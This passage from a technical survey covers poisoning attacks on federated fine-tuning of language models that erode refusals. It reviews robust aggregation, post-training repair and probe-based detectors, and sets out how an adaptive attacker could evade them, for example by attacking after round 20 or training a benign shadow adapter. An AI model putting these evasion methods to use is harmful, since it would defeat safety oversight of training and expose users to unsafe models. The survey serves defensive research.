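| Trimmed mean | 26.35 | 9.62 | 14.04 | 5.96 |
| Krum | 27.88 | 16.73 | 9.42 | 7.89 |
| DnC | 25.38 | 12.12 | 7.12 | 9.04 |
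| FoolsGold | 25.00 | 12.12 | 10.96 | 6.35 |
| Residual | 23.65 | 10.19 | 10.77 | 6.15 |

DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the updates that lie furthest along it. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, as updates from Sybil identities might. Residual gives less weight to values that deviate from the trend across clients.

In the first column, Krum did best of the six robust rules, but it recovered less than two of the forty points lost to the attack. AdvBench has 520 requests, so that gain amounts to ten more safe answers. The largest gain in the table, 5.38 points, is also Krum's. DnC did better on a cruder measure that looks for stock phrases of refusal. In the last column's setting, it scored 45.58, compared with 30.58 for plain averaging, but MD-Judge rated only 9% of that model's answers as safe.

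The attack hardly affected the quality of ordinary responses. On a standard helpfulness test scored out of ten, the score of the model in the first column fell from 4.19 to 4.14.

### Why robust aggregation failed

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to similarities between ordinary and harmful training examples. Both teach the model to answer requests directly and in detail, and only the honest examples that contain a refusal teach it not to answer. An adversarial client's update therefore changes the weights in mostly the same way as an honest client's update.

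To check this, they ran another federation with two clients for each of three honest datasets and two harmful ones. At round 100 they compared the directions of the clients' updates using cosine similarity, which is 1 for updates that point the same way and 0 for updates at right angles. The harmful clients did not form a cluster, and Krum gave two honest clients a weight of zero.

Even honest data can weaken a model's refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that harmless-looking examples can do this, and that they pass the filters that catch openly harmful text. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful examples were enough to start eroding refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, compared with the 1,500 that the three adversarial clients had in the 2024 experiment.

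However, the design of that experiment put the robust rules at a disadvantage. With three clients in a round, Krum's guarantee doesn't hold if even one is an adversary, and about 71% of rounds had at least one. Attackers were the majority in about 18% of rounds, as calculated in the previous section. The results therefore can't separate the effect of similar updates from the effect of small samples.

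Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024), in *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, removed the sampling problem by having all 15 clients take part in every round. Three were adversarial. The starting model was Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, which already had safety training and answered only 1.3% of the AdvBench requests harmfully. The twelve honest clients trained on medical exam questions, on mathematics problems, or on one subject for six clients and the other for the remaining six. After 20 rounds, the model's harmful answers had risen to these levels:

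| Harmful answers, % | All medical | All mathematics | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 83.5 | 49.5 | 77.5 |
| Median | 84.5 | 40.5 | 80.0 |
| Geometric median | 83.5 | 46.5 | 76.0 |
| DnC | 1.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0 | 3.0 | 81.0 |

The median and the geometric median failed even though only a fifth of the clients were adversarial, so small samples can't be the whole explanation. DnC blocked the attack almost completely with medical data, but did worse than plain averaging with mathematics. ClippedClustering shortens unusually long updates, sorts the updates into groups and keeps the largest group. It worked when the honest clients shared a subject, but did no better than plain averaging when they were split between two subjects, because they no longer formed a single group.

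### Repairing the model after training

Because the server couldn't identify the adversarial clients, Ye and colleagues had it repair the model after the last round by training the combined adapter for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples of its own. Some examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and others pair ordinary requests with helpful answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

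The server can take the examples from an existing dataset. It can also ask another language model to invent harmful questions, then ask that model to answer each one with a warning attached that the question is dangerous. Or it can have the attacked model write both the questions and the answers.

| Safe answers, % | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails attack | LMSYS-Chat, generated attack | WildChat, BeaverTails attack | WildChat, generated attack |
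|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, no repair | 25.96 | 11.35 | 12.31 | 5.78 |
| Repair with an existing dataset | 44.23 | 34.32 | 17.50 | 13.27 |
| Repair with another model's examples | 84.23 | 83.08 | 82.12 | 72.50 |
| Repair with the model's own examples | 72.88 | 72.69 | 57.69 | 62.12 |

The generated-attack columns may overstate how well the repair works, because Ye and colleagues used the same invented questions for the attack and the defence. The server could have trained the model to refuse the same questions that the attackers had taught it to answer. The BeaverTails columns don't have this problem, and the results there are just as good.

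The repaired model in the first column gave safe answers 84% of the time, compared with 66% for the model trained without attackers. So the repair gave the model a stricter policy from the server rather than restoring the one that honest clients would have produced. The same repair raised the WildChat model's score from 43.27 to 74.62 even without an attack. Combining it with any of the six robust rules gave scores between 82 and 88, which suggests that the server's examples determine the outcome and the aggregation rule hardly matters.

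This repair lets the server's operator, or whichever language model wrote the refusals, make the final decision about what the model should decline. If a group of clinics had trained a model to discuss drug doses frankly, and the server's examples included refusals of such questions, the repair would remove an honest preference along with the damage. Ye and colleagues didn't measure how often a repaired model refused harmless requests, so the effect on honest clients is unknown. They did find that, in the first column's setting, the helpfulness score fell from 4.14 to 3.73 when the model wrote its own examples and rose slightly, to 4.23, when another model wrote them.

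Li, Ngai and colleagues found a clearer drawback to using safety data to restore refusals. In one run, three attackers took part only in the first five rounds. The share of harmful answers reached 57% on AdvBench and 65% on another benchmark, and it barely changed while honest clients kept training. Three clients with safety data then took over for the final rounds and brought it below 10%. But Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost up to 3% of its accuracy on the medical questions the clients had trained it for, and 20% on mathematics.

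This kind of repair also fixes only the fault the server targets. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes the opposite attack, which uses refusal training to plant a bias, and more refusal examples would not correct that. Neither repair experiment included a backdoor with a secret trigger.

### Safe-FedLLM and its probe

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) also tried to identify adversarial clients from their updates. They trained a classifier, called a *probe*, on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates, rather than comparing the updates with one another.

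The probe uses only a small part of the adapter, the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer. Let $B_0$ be their starting values and $B_t$ their values after $t$ local training steps. The change $B_t - B_0$, written out as one long list and scaled to length 1, gives the input $\tilde{x}$. Scaling removes the size of the update, so the probe judges only its direction. It then computes the probability that the update is malicious:

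$$s = \sigma(a^\top \tilde{x} + c)$$

Training sets the weights $a$ and the constant $c$ before the federation starts, and they stay fixed afterwards. An update counts as malicious if $s$ is at least 0.8.

Tao and colleagues turned these judgements into a trust factor $w_i$ for each client in three ways:

| Variant | What the probe examines | How it sets $w_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Step | The client's update after each of its ten training steps | The share of steps judged harmless, over all rounds so far, with older rounds counting less |
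| Client | The client's finished update | One minus an adjusted version of $s$, averaged over the client's rounds |
| Shadow | Each step of a second adapter, which the client trains only for this check | $(1-\rho)^7$, where $\rho$ is the share of steps judged malicious |

The server multiplies each client's usual weight by its trust factor. If client $i$ has $n_i$ examples and sends the update $\Delta_i$, the new model is

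$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^{t} + \sum_{i \in S_t} \frac{n_i w_i}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j w_j}\,\Delta_i$$

Suppose three clients have equal amounts of data and the shadow check flags no steps from two of them. If it flags half of the third client's steps as malicious, that client's trust factor is 0.008 and its weight falls from 33% to 0.4%. The exponent also heavily penalises honest clients for the check's mistakes. If the third client is honest but one in ten of its steps is wrongly flagged, its trust factor is 0.48 and its weight falls to 19%. When the average trust factor in a round is below 0.2, the server skips the round and keeps the old model.

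The experiments copied the 2024 setup of ten clients, three per round and 100 rounds, but used newer models. In these results, three of the ten clients trained on BeaverTails:

| Safe answers, % | Llama-3.1-8B, LMSYS-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B, WildChat | Qwen2.5-7B, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attackers | 75.77 | 53.85 | 96.15 | 95.00 |
| FedAvg | 14.81 | 7.88 | 44.23 | 37.69 |
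| Multi-Krum | 20.58 | 4.42 | 59.04 | 60.96 |
| DnC | 16.92 | 6.35 | 67.12 | 64.62 |
| Step | 76.35 | 52.50 | 58.46 | 72.12 |
| Client | 65.96 | 54.81 | 56.73 | 75.77 |
| Shadow | 77.12 | 51.35 | 96.92 | 95.96 |

The shadow variant kept the model about as safe as it would have been without attackers in all four settings. It still worked when half of the clients were adversarial, scoring 75.38 in the first column's setting, because the probe works without an honest majority. Helpfulness was unaffected, at 3.20 compared with 3.18 under plain averaging.

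The other two variants did less well on Qwen, where DnC beat both with the LMSYS-Chat data. DnC and Multi-Krum also improved on plain averaging by 15 to 27 points on this model, so robust rules do not always fail as they did in 2024.

The shadow check doubles the number of trained parameters and raises memory use from 20.6 to 41.2 GB, which is a heavy demand if each client must meet it on its own hardware.

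### How a classifier can separate updates that look alike

Ye and colleagues found no clusters among the updates, but the shadow variant of the probe identified every malicious client when 30% of clients were malicious, and it flagged no honest ones. The two findings are compatible because cosine similarity weights every part of an update equally, while a trained classifier does not.

Suppose that every update has length 1 and that honest and malicious updates differ consistently in only one direction, along which honest updates have a component of +0.1 and malicious ones −0.1. This component adds 0.01 to the similarity between two updates of the same kind and subtracts 0.01 from the similarity between two of different kinds. If the similarity between honest clients already varies by 0.1 because they write about different things, the resulting gap of 0.02 will be too small to notice.

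A classifier that has learned the direction that separates the two groups of updates can ignore the rest of each update. If the rest is spread evenly over 40,000 numbers, it typically contributes about $1/\sqrt{40{,}000} = 0.005$ along any one direction. The component of 0.1 is twenty times as large, so the two groups hardly overlap. The classifier needs labelled examples to find that direction, and a server using Krum or the median has none.

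Ye and colleagues compared updates at round 100, whereas Tao and colleagues trained their probe on updates from the first ten rounds. Tao and colleagues found that the step and client variants became less precise as training went on and the shared model changed, so they stopped updating the trust factors after round 20. Results for the shadow adapter, which stays separate from the shared model, remained stable.

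*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that weights carry this kind of information. The researchers reduced each finished adapter to 20 summary statistics and trained a classifier that distinguished backdoored adapters from clean ones with 100% accuracy across three model families. None of these adapters came from federated training, and the classifier again needed labelled examples of the attack.

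### Unfamiliar data

A linear classifier with thousands of inputs can easily learn features peculiar to its training data. To guard against this, Tao and colleagues trained the probe on examples that the simulated clients never used. But the examples came from the same four datasets that supplied the clients, so the probe had already learned what updates from BeaverTails or WildChat look like. Its near-perfect detection shows that it can recognise new samples of familiar data, which is easier than recognising a new kind of attack.

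The probe also doesn't transfer well from one model to another. Every client must start its adapter from the same random values that the probe's training used, because the same change in $B$ has a different effect when $A$ is different.

Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closest to an independent test in *Safe-FCL*. They ran all three variants on Llama-3.1-8B while the subject of the training data changed every 100 rounds, from physical safety to privacy, fraud and digital security. Three of the ten clients were malicious. The scores are averages over the subjects covered so far, so they aren't comparable with the AdvBench figures above.

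| Safe answers, % | After one subject | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 41.26 | 59.44 | 42.89 | 52.62 |
| Step | 85.31 | 93.48 | 53.14 | 93.65 |
| Client | 57.58 | 71.68 | 47.48 | 74.94 |
| Shadow | 48.25 | 95.11 | 83.37 | 95.34 |
| Safe-FCL | 92.31 | 96.62 | 87.57 | 95.98 |

The shadow variant, which had looked almost flawless, began only seven points above plain averaging. It later recovered, but the step variant collapsed on the third subject. When Ma and colleagues tested the detectors without further training on a fifth subject, discrimination and interpersonal harm, the shadow detector was right 77.17% of the time and the other two about 91%. The perfect detection rates did not carry over to another team's data, though part of the drop may be because Ma and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had less reason to tune these variants carefully.

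Their own method, Safe-FCL, keeps training the detector as subjects change, while restricting changes that would make it forget earlier attacks. It reached 96.60% on the fifth subject. But to learn each new subject, the detector needs sample updates from both honest and malicious clients, so a real server would have to simulate an attack before anyone had carried it out.

### Attackers who know about the probe

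Neither Tao and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested an attacker who tries to evade detection, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge this. The published designs have several weaknesses that such an attacker could exploit.

The trust factors in the step and client variants stop changing after round 20. A client could therefore train honestly for 20 rounds, earn a high trust factor and attack in the remaining 80. The probe also examines only the first layer. An attacker could compute that layer's update from harmless data and the other layers' updates from harmful data, although nobody has measured how much of the attack's effect would remain.

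A more basic weakness of the shadow variant is that the client trains the shadow adapter itself, and the server never adds that adapter to the model. An adversarial client could train the shadow adapter on harmless conversations and the real one on harmful answers. The probe would then correctly classify the shadow adapter as harmless, and the server would give the real update full weight. Tao and colleagues describe no way to check that a client used the same data for both. The client variant is harder to fool in this way because it evaluates the finished update, but it was much less effective in several tests.

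Safe-FCL inherits the problem. It too scores a separate training run, and then examines the real update for unusual changes in each part of the model. If $s_i$ is the client's safety score and $D_{i,m}$ measures how unusual its update to part $m$ is, the server multiplies that part by

$$g_{i,m} = e^{-\lambda(1-s_i)D_{i,m}}$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. A client that fakes a perfect score of $s_i = 1$ gets $g_{i,m} = 1$ however strange its real update is, so passing the first check switches off the second.

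Other recent defences rely on cooperation or assume a weaker attacker. *FedDetox* (2026) removes toxic examples on the client's device, which helps clients who don't know that their data is harmful but doesn't stop attackers who can turn the filter off. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) needs no labelled attacks. The server compares clients' changes to the small set of parameters that rescale signals between a model's layers, and drops clients whose changes differ too much from the others'. Li, Park and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, and exclude Sybil attacks and attackers who imitate honest changes. Their attackers trained on wrong words instead of fluent harmful answers, and their tests measured how well the model predicted text, so it is unknown whether the method protects refusals.

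### Would the results hold for preference pairs?

The attack could be easier or harder to detect in DPO than in instruction tuning. In instruction tuning, training on harmful answers resembles training on ordinary examples, because both teach the model to answer. In DPO, an honest client and an attacker who compare the same refusal with the same harmful answer push the model in exactly opposite directions, which should make the attacker easier to detect. But many honest comparisons reward detailed answers over evasive ones, and a client with only such comparisons might look like an attacker. An attacker may also need a different amount of false data in DPO. *FedDetox* cites work by Pathmanathan in which poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to corrupt DPO.

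Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, used preference pairs, but not federated training. Paul trained 38 adapters for a small Llama model, some of them using DPO with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in comparisons about either harmlessness or helpfulness. The adapters trained on swapped harmlessness labels complied with 26.6% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for the healthy ones. A classifier that used only the adapters' weights separated the healthy adapters from the swapped ones without error, and also told the two kinds of swap apart.

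Paul made some adapters without gradient training, by inserting a chosen direction directly into the weights. The same classifier failed completely on these, rating every one healthier than every DPO adapter. A federated client could use such a method too because it controls the numbers it sends, although these adapters were so crude that the model stopped writing coherent text.

The classifier may also have achieved its perfect score on DPO adapters by recognising the training method, since Paul made the healthy adapters by instruction tuning on the preferred answers and the harmful ones by DPO. In a federation that uses DPO, every client would use the same method, so the server would have to tell honest comparisons from swapped ones. The study did not test this, because it included no adapters trained by DPO on honest comparisons.

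## Telling an attack from honest disagreement

In the experiments on refusals, researchers decided in advance which clients were malicious. A real server has to identify them, and sometimes an honest client sends exactly what an attacker would. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a community that distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. Both might prefer an answer that warns against a vaccine to one that recommends it. If they submit the same comparisons, the same training produces the same update for both. Jiang and colleagues write that "no existing method handles this."

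### Ten reports with two explanations

Suppose seven of ten clients report +1 for the answer that recommends the vaccine, and three report −1. The server must estimate the average of the honest reports. That average is 0.4 if all ten clients are honest, but 1.0 if the three who reported −1 are attackers.

The server sees the same ten numbers in both cases, so any fixed rule gives the same result $m$ in both. The two possible errors satisfy

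$$|m - 0.4| + |1.0 - m| \ge 0.6$$

The same reports could come from honest clients who disagree or from a group in which three clients are lying. For any combined result, the errors in these two cases add up to at least 0.6, so at least one of them is 0.3 or more. The safest result is 0.7, which is off by 0.3 in both cases. The plain average is exactly right if everyone is honest and off by 0.6 if the three are lying, and the reverse is true of the median. Picking a result at random doesn't help, because the expected errors still add up to at least 0.6. Signatures and more rounds of training don't help either, because they don't change the reports.

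The true limit is worse, because the liars could also be among the seven clients who reported +1. If three of them are lying, the honest reports are four +1s and three −1s, which average 0.14. If the server has no information except that at most three clients lie, the honest average could be as low as 0.14 or as high as 1.0, so the server can't guarantee an error below 0.43.

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, prove the general result. If $N$ clients send updates of length at most $\Delta$, and $f$ of them are malicious, no rule can guarantee an error smaller than

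$$\frac{f}{N-f}\,\Delta$$

This holds even if the server knows the exact number of attackers. The proof assumes nothing about the honest clients except the limit on length, so they may have opposite preferences, as people often do. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that people would complete the phrase "vaccines are" in different ways however many examples each person supplied, whereas they usually give a picture the same label. This is a reason not to rely too much on defences tested only on pictures.

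In one of their illustrations, one user in a thousand is malicious and the model has $10^{12}$ parameters. They calculate that no rule can guarantee a squared error below $10^6$, which is an error of length 1,000. This is less alarming than it sounds, because they assume that honest updates can be a million long, about a thousand times the length of that error.

These proofs concern attackers who send what honest dissenters would send. Many attackers send something different, and the probe that Tao and colleagues trained could often recognise these attackers' updates. But the tests included no honest clients with unpopular views, so they don't show that a classifier can tell an attack from dissent.

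### How disagreement limits robust training

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, extend the argument from single reports to training. Let $\delta$ be the share of clients that may be adversarial, and let $\zeta^2$ be an upper limit on the average squared distance between honest clients' gradients and their mean. A share $\delta$ of the clients has unusual data. They may be honest, or they may be attackers imitating honest clients with such data. The best model is different in each case, but the server can't tell which case it faces. Whatever algorithm it uses, in one of the two cases the average honest gradient at the final model has a length of at least

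$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\delta}\;\zeta$$

At the best model, that gradient would be zero. For the ten reports, the construction sets $\delta = 0.3$ and $\zeta^2 = 1.2$, which gives 0.3 again. Doubling honest disagreement doubles the unavoidable error, while cutting the adversarial share to a quarter only halves it.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that disagreement can also reduce the number of attackers that any method can withstand. They let the differences between honest clients grow as the model moves away from its best shared version:

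$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\lVert \nabla L_i - \nabla L_H\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \nabla L_H\rVert^2$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss of client $i$, and $L_H$ is the average loss over the set $H$ of honest clients. At the best shared model the average gradient is zero, so $G$ limits the disagreement that remains there. $B$ limits how fast the differences grow elsewhere. With $f$ adversaries among $n$ clients, no algorithm can guarantee any limit on the error unless

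$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

Below that share, the loss of the trained model can still exceed the lowest achievable loss by at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$$

where $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the average loss. With ten clients, the middle factor takes these values:

| Adversaries among ten clients | $B = 0$ | $B = 1$ | $B = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
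| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | No guarantee possible |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3.00 | No guarantee possible |
| 4 | 2.00 | No guarantee possible | No guarantee possible |

In an experiment with handwritten digits, Allouah and colleagues gave each client examples of only one digit. They tried the trimmed mean, Krum, the median and the geometric median, and all four failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients, although earlier theory allowed up to half.

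Both theorems use losses that curve upwards everywhere and have a single minimum, unlike the loss of a language model. The results still matter, because a method that is guaranteed to work on every loss must also work on these. But the results describe the worst case, and a particular group of clients may do better.

The limits on how much honest clients can differ are easier to justify for some models than for others. In the log-linear version of DPO described earlier, each comparison has a gradient no longer than $\beta\lVert v\rVert$. If the features are bounded, honest clients' gradients can differ by only a fixed amount, and the condition holds with $B = 0$. A full neural network has no such simple limit, and neither team measured these quantities on human preferences.

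### Bucketing and mixing

Robust rules can ignore honest minorities even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients and made some digits much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, compared with 89.90% for Krum, 82.60% for the geometric median and 80.36% for the median. They say these lower scores correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits.

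An attacker can make this worse with a *mimic* attack, in which every adversarial client sends the same update as one chosen honest client, giving that client's data too much influence. The server has no grounds for rejecting the copies, because the original is honest. With five attackers among 25 clients, accuracy fell to 64.27% for the median and 37.33% for Krum, while plain averaging reached 92.73%.

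To reduce the problem, Karimireddy and colleagues propose *bucketing*, in which the server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies a robust rule to the averages. The averages differ less than the individual updates, but one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average. With groups of two, accuracy under the mimic attack rose from 78.93% to 91.17% for the geometric median and to 78.60% for the median.

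Suppose the server buckets the ten reports into five random pairs and takes the median of the pairs' averages. With probability 2/3, the three −1s land in different pairs, so the averages are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the median is 0. Otherwise, the median is 1. Over many rounds, the result averages 0.33. This is close to the right answer if everyone is honest (0.4), but far from it if the three clients are lying (1.0). The theorem for bucketing doesn't cover the case where they are lying, because three attackers can corrupt three of the five pairs. With 30% of the clients adversarial, it doesn't cover groups of any size.

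*Fixing by Mixing* proposes *nearest neighbour mixing* instead. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. With $f = 3$, each +1 stays at 1, because the seven updates closest to it are all +1. Each −1 becomes 0.14, the average of three −1s and four +1s. The median is still 1.0, so the dissenters have no effect on it.

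This follows from how *Fixing by Mixing* defines robustness in general. It uses the bound given earlier for the altered version of Krum, with other values of $\kappa$. The bound must hold for every set of $n-f$ clients. The seven who reported +1 form such a set, and their spread is zero, so a robust rule must return exactly 1.0. A server that satisfies the definition therefore has to ignore the three dissenters completely, even if they are honest.

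Mixing worked much better than bucketing when its developers compared them on handwritten digits. Four of the 17 clients were adversarial, and honest clients held very different mixtures of digits. The table gives the lowest accuracy for each method across five attacks:

| Rule | Alone, % | With bucketing, % | With mixing, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19 | 36.10 | 70.07 |
| Geometric median | 57.86 | 39.83 | 75.27 |
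| Median | 19.48 | 42.80 | 75.20 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45 | 42.80 | 79.04 |

Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.03%, so even the best combination lost 19 points.

The clients in these experiments held different digits but labelled them consistently, so one network could fit all their data. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then approach the best model if the share of attackers is small enough. As the model improves, honest clients' gradients shrink and become more alike, which makes attempts to derail training stand out.

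Opposed preferences violate that assumption. Suppose two honest clients rank the same two answers to a prompt in opposite orders. Under DPO, one client's gradient fades only as the model's margin for the first answer grows, and the other's fades only as that margin becomes strongly negative, so no model makes both gradients vanish. Adding parameters doesn't help, because both clients send the same prompt and nothing in the model's input distinguishes them. The more hopeful theorem therefore applies when clients ask about different topics, but not when they disagree about the same answer.

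### Trusted clients and agreed answers

To distinguish attacks from honest disagreement more reliably, the server needs information that the updates don't contain. *Fixing by Mixing* notes that a node in a network without a server can compare incoming updates with its own, which it knows to be honest, but a server has no reliable update to compare with.

Jiang and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted *anchor clients* to define a safe region for updates. The server would reject any update whose direction or size deviated too far from the anchor clients' updates.

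An anchor gives the server limited help, because it shows that some honest people hold a view but not how many of those who report it are honest. Suppose the server knows that one of the three clients who reported −1 is honest. If the other two are attackers, the honest average is 0.75. If three of the clients who reported +1 are attackers instead, it is still 0.14. The best possible guarantee improves from 0.43 to 0.30.

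As with the trusted clients in EnCAgg, the choice of anchors matters. If the anchors are all hospitals, the server may exclude the community that distrusts hospitals. An attacker who copies a hospital's updates, or changes them only slightly, stays inside the safe region. Some defences without anchors have a similar weakness. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) describes one that looks for gradients pointing away from the honest average, on the assumption that honest clients' gradients broadly agree with it.

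Jiang and colleagues also suggest testing clients on questions with a known safe answer. If a client prefers instructions for poisoning someone to a refusal, the server rejects its contribution. This test doesn't require most clients to be honest, and it could catch a careless attacker.

A check of this kind works best on questions that hardly anyone disputes. But an attacker can answer all of those correctly and lie only about vaccines, or only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* describes federated clients that train a model to refuse one chosen topic. A test for harmful answers could easily miss this attack, because a refusal looks safe. If the server adds disputed questions to catch more attackers, it also rejects honest clients who disagree with its answers. For example, a question about whether to follow a doctor's advice would exclude much of the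 distrustful community.

Jiang and colleagues call both ideas heuristics that make attacks harder without solving the underlying problem. That seems fair, but they report no tests of either idea, so it's unknown how many honest clients each would reject.

### A limit on honest differences

The server could instead assume that honest clients never differ by more than a certain amount. Jiang and colleagues suggest starting from a shared distribution of preferences and treating a client as adversarial if its own distribution is too far from the shared one. They measure this with the *Wasserstein distance*. Turning one distribution into the other means moving probability, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total of each amount moved multiplied by how far it moves. For a single question with two answers one unit apart, it is the difference between the two distributions in the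 share of people who prefer the first answer.

Suppose 55% of people prefer the safe answer in the shared distribution, and the server allows clients a distance of up to 0.3 from it. The server then accepts clients whose reported support is between 25% and 85%, so it rejects an honest community where 20% prefer the safe answer but accepts an attacker who reports 25%. If a fifth of the clients are attackers who do this, and the others average 55%, overall support falls to 49% and the safe answer loses its majority.

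A limit of 0.1 would prevent this, because attackers could then report no less than 45%, which would leave overall support at 53%. But the server would also reject every honest community where support is below 45%. Any limit involves this trade-off, because it controls both how far an accepted attacker can shift the result and how unusual an honest community can be without being rejected.

Jiang and colleagues argue that this criterion doesn't depend on honest clients having similar gradients. But applying it requires the server to know something about each client's preferences, and a federated server receives only updates. If clients report their own preferences, attackers can falsely report acceptable ones.

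### Grouping clients and giving each group a model

Clustering algorithms can separate the seven clients from the three without a limit set in advance, but they can't show whether the smaller group is honest. A server that keeps only the largest group ignores the minority, while averaging all the groups lets attackers influence the result again.

*Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (2026) compares clients' updates in pairs and keeps a client that is compatible with a large enough share of the others. Its guarantee of correct selection assumes that every pair of one benign and one contaminated client leaves a measurable signal. The paper calls this condition mild, which is true for a client with corrupted numbers, but an attacker who sends exactly what an honest client would send leaves no signal. The method also assumes that benign clients share a common structure,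 so an honest minority without it could look contaminated.

Training a separate model for each group, as FedBiscuit does with its selectors, avoids the two-explanations argument, because the proof depends on the server having to return a single result for everyone. If the seven get a model trained on +1 and the three get one trained on −1, each group gets a model that matches its reports. This protects the seven if the three are attackers and still serves the three if they are honest. Jiang and colleagues favour personal adapters, mixtures of models and adjustable models for this reason. They add that centralised training doesn't remove disagreement either, and typically favours the majority.

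This protection lasts only while the groups stay separate. In the personalised version of federated DPO described earlier, an attacker can still influence everyone through the shared base model. FedBiscuit also combines its selectors through a vote.

Attackers can also join the group they want to harm. For example, a federation of 100 clients might include three honest clients from a small community. If four attackers imitate the community's preferences long enough to join its group, they make up only 4% of the federation but 57% of the group, and can outvote the people whose views the separate model was meant to protect. A larger minimum group size would make this harder, but it could force the community into a group with people who hold different views.

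### Rules that nobody votes on

Some decisions may not need to depend on clients' preferences. If a server's operator has already decided that the model must not give bomb-making instructions, the server doesn't have to estimate how many clients honestly want them. Even a large majority of attackers could not change that rule by voting, provided the server can enforce it.

Jiang and colleagues suggest several ways to do so. The server could filter uploaded models, require every client to train on safety data, or adjust the combined model after each round. For the last option, let $\bar\theta$ be the combined model and $C(\theta)$ the share of harmful requests that a model with parameters $\theta$ answers. The server would look for the closest model that keeps this share below a limit $\varepsilon$:

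$$\min_{\theta}\ \lVert \theta - \bar\theta \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\theta) \le \varepsilon$$

The server can only estimate $C$ on the requests it tests, so a backdoor with an unknown trigger could survive. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that hard-coded rules, further training and prepared prompts are far from guaranteeing security, at least in their current form. In reply to a similar objection, Jiang and colleagues say that centralised training doesn't guarantee safety either.

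A more basic objection is that someone has to choose the rules. Hoang argues that people's preferences may never converge, so they need to agree on some way of handling disagreement. If a server's operator writes the rules alone, the operator decides the questions that decentralised training was supposed to open to other people. Expert opinion can also be wrong about a minority. El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention that the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual once listed homosexuality as a mental illness. A safety rule based on that manual would have treated honest objections as attacks.

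Jiang and colleagues leave open who should control the server, how anyone would audit clients' contributions, and what a community could do if the combined model harmed it. A fixed rule is easiest to justify when the harm is severe and nearly everyone accepts the rule, as with bomb-making instructions. But such a rule doesn't determine which vaccine answer the model should prefer. A rule broad enough to decide that would stop the attacker but also overrule the community, no matter how many of its members were honest.

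## Combining ratings when people misreport to get their way

Some clients misreport their preferences to get a model that suits them better. A restaurant owner might give a score of zero to every answer that recommends a competitor, even though she thinks some of them are good, because she wants the model to recommend her own restaurant. A *strategic* client like this lies only when lying brings the model closer to its own tastes, unlike an attacker who swaps labels to make the model worse.

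A server can remove a strategic client's reason to lie by combining ratings with a *strategyproof* rule, under which no participant can get a result they like better by misreporting than by telling the truth, whatever the others report. An attacker also gains nothing by disguising its aims, but the rule still counts its harmful preference along with everyone else's. The server therefore also has to limit each participant's influence.

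### One false score

Suppose five clients honestly rate an answer at 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows what happens when one of them lies.

| Rule | All honest | The client at 0.8 reports 0 | The client at 0.6 reports 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Median | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

One client can force the minimum to 0 by reporting a false 0, or the maximum to 1 by reporting a false 1. If the server rejects scores outside the scale, one client can move the average of $n$ scores by at most $1/n$, which is 0.2 with five clients and 0.01 with 100. It can move the median only as far as a neighbouring score, but that is sometimes a larger change. If the honest scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, a false 0 from the client at 0.9 lowers the median from 0.5 to 0.2 and the average by only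 0.18.

The median's main advantage is that it doesn't reward exaggeration. Suppose each client wants the combined score to be as close as possible to its own. Under averaging, the client at 0.7 can make the combined score exactly 0.7 by reporting 0.9. If everyone exaggerates, the clients at 0.3 and 0.6 report 0 and the others report 1. The average is then 0.6, and no client can do better by changing only its own report. But the server has lost most of the information about what the clients think. Under the median, the client at 0.9 gains nothing by reporting 1, because any report above 0.7 gives the same median.

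This argument breaks down when the server uses the medians to choose between answers:

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
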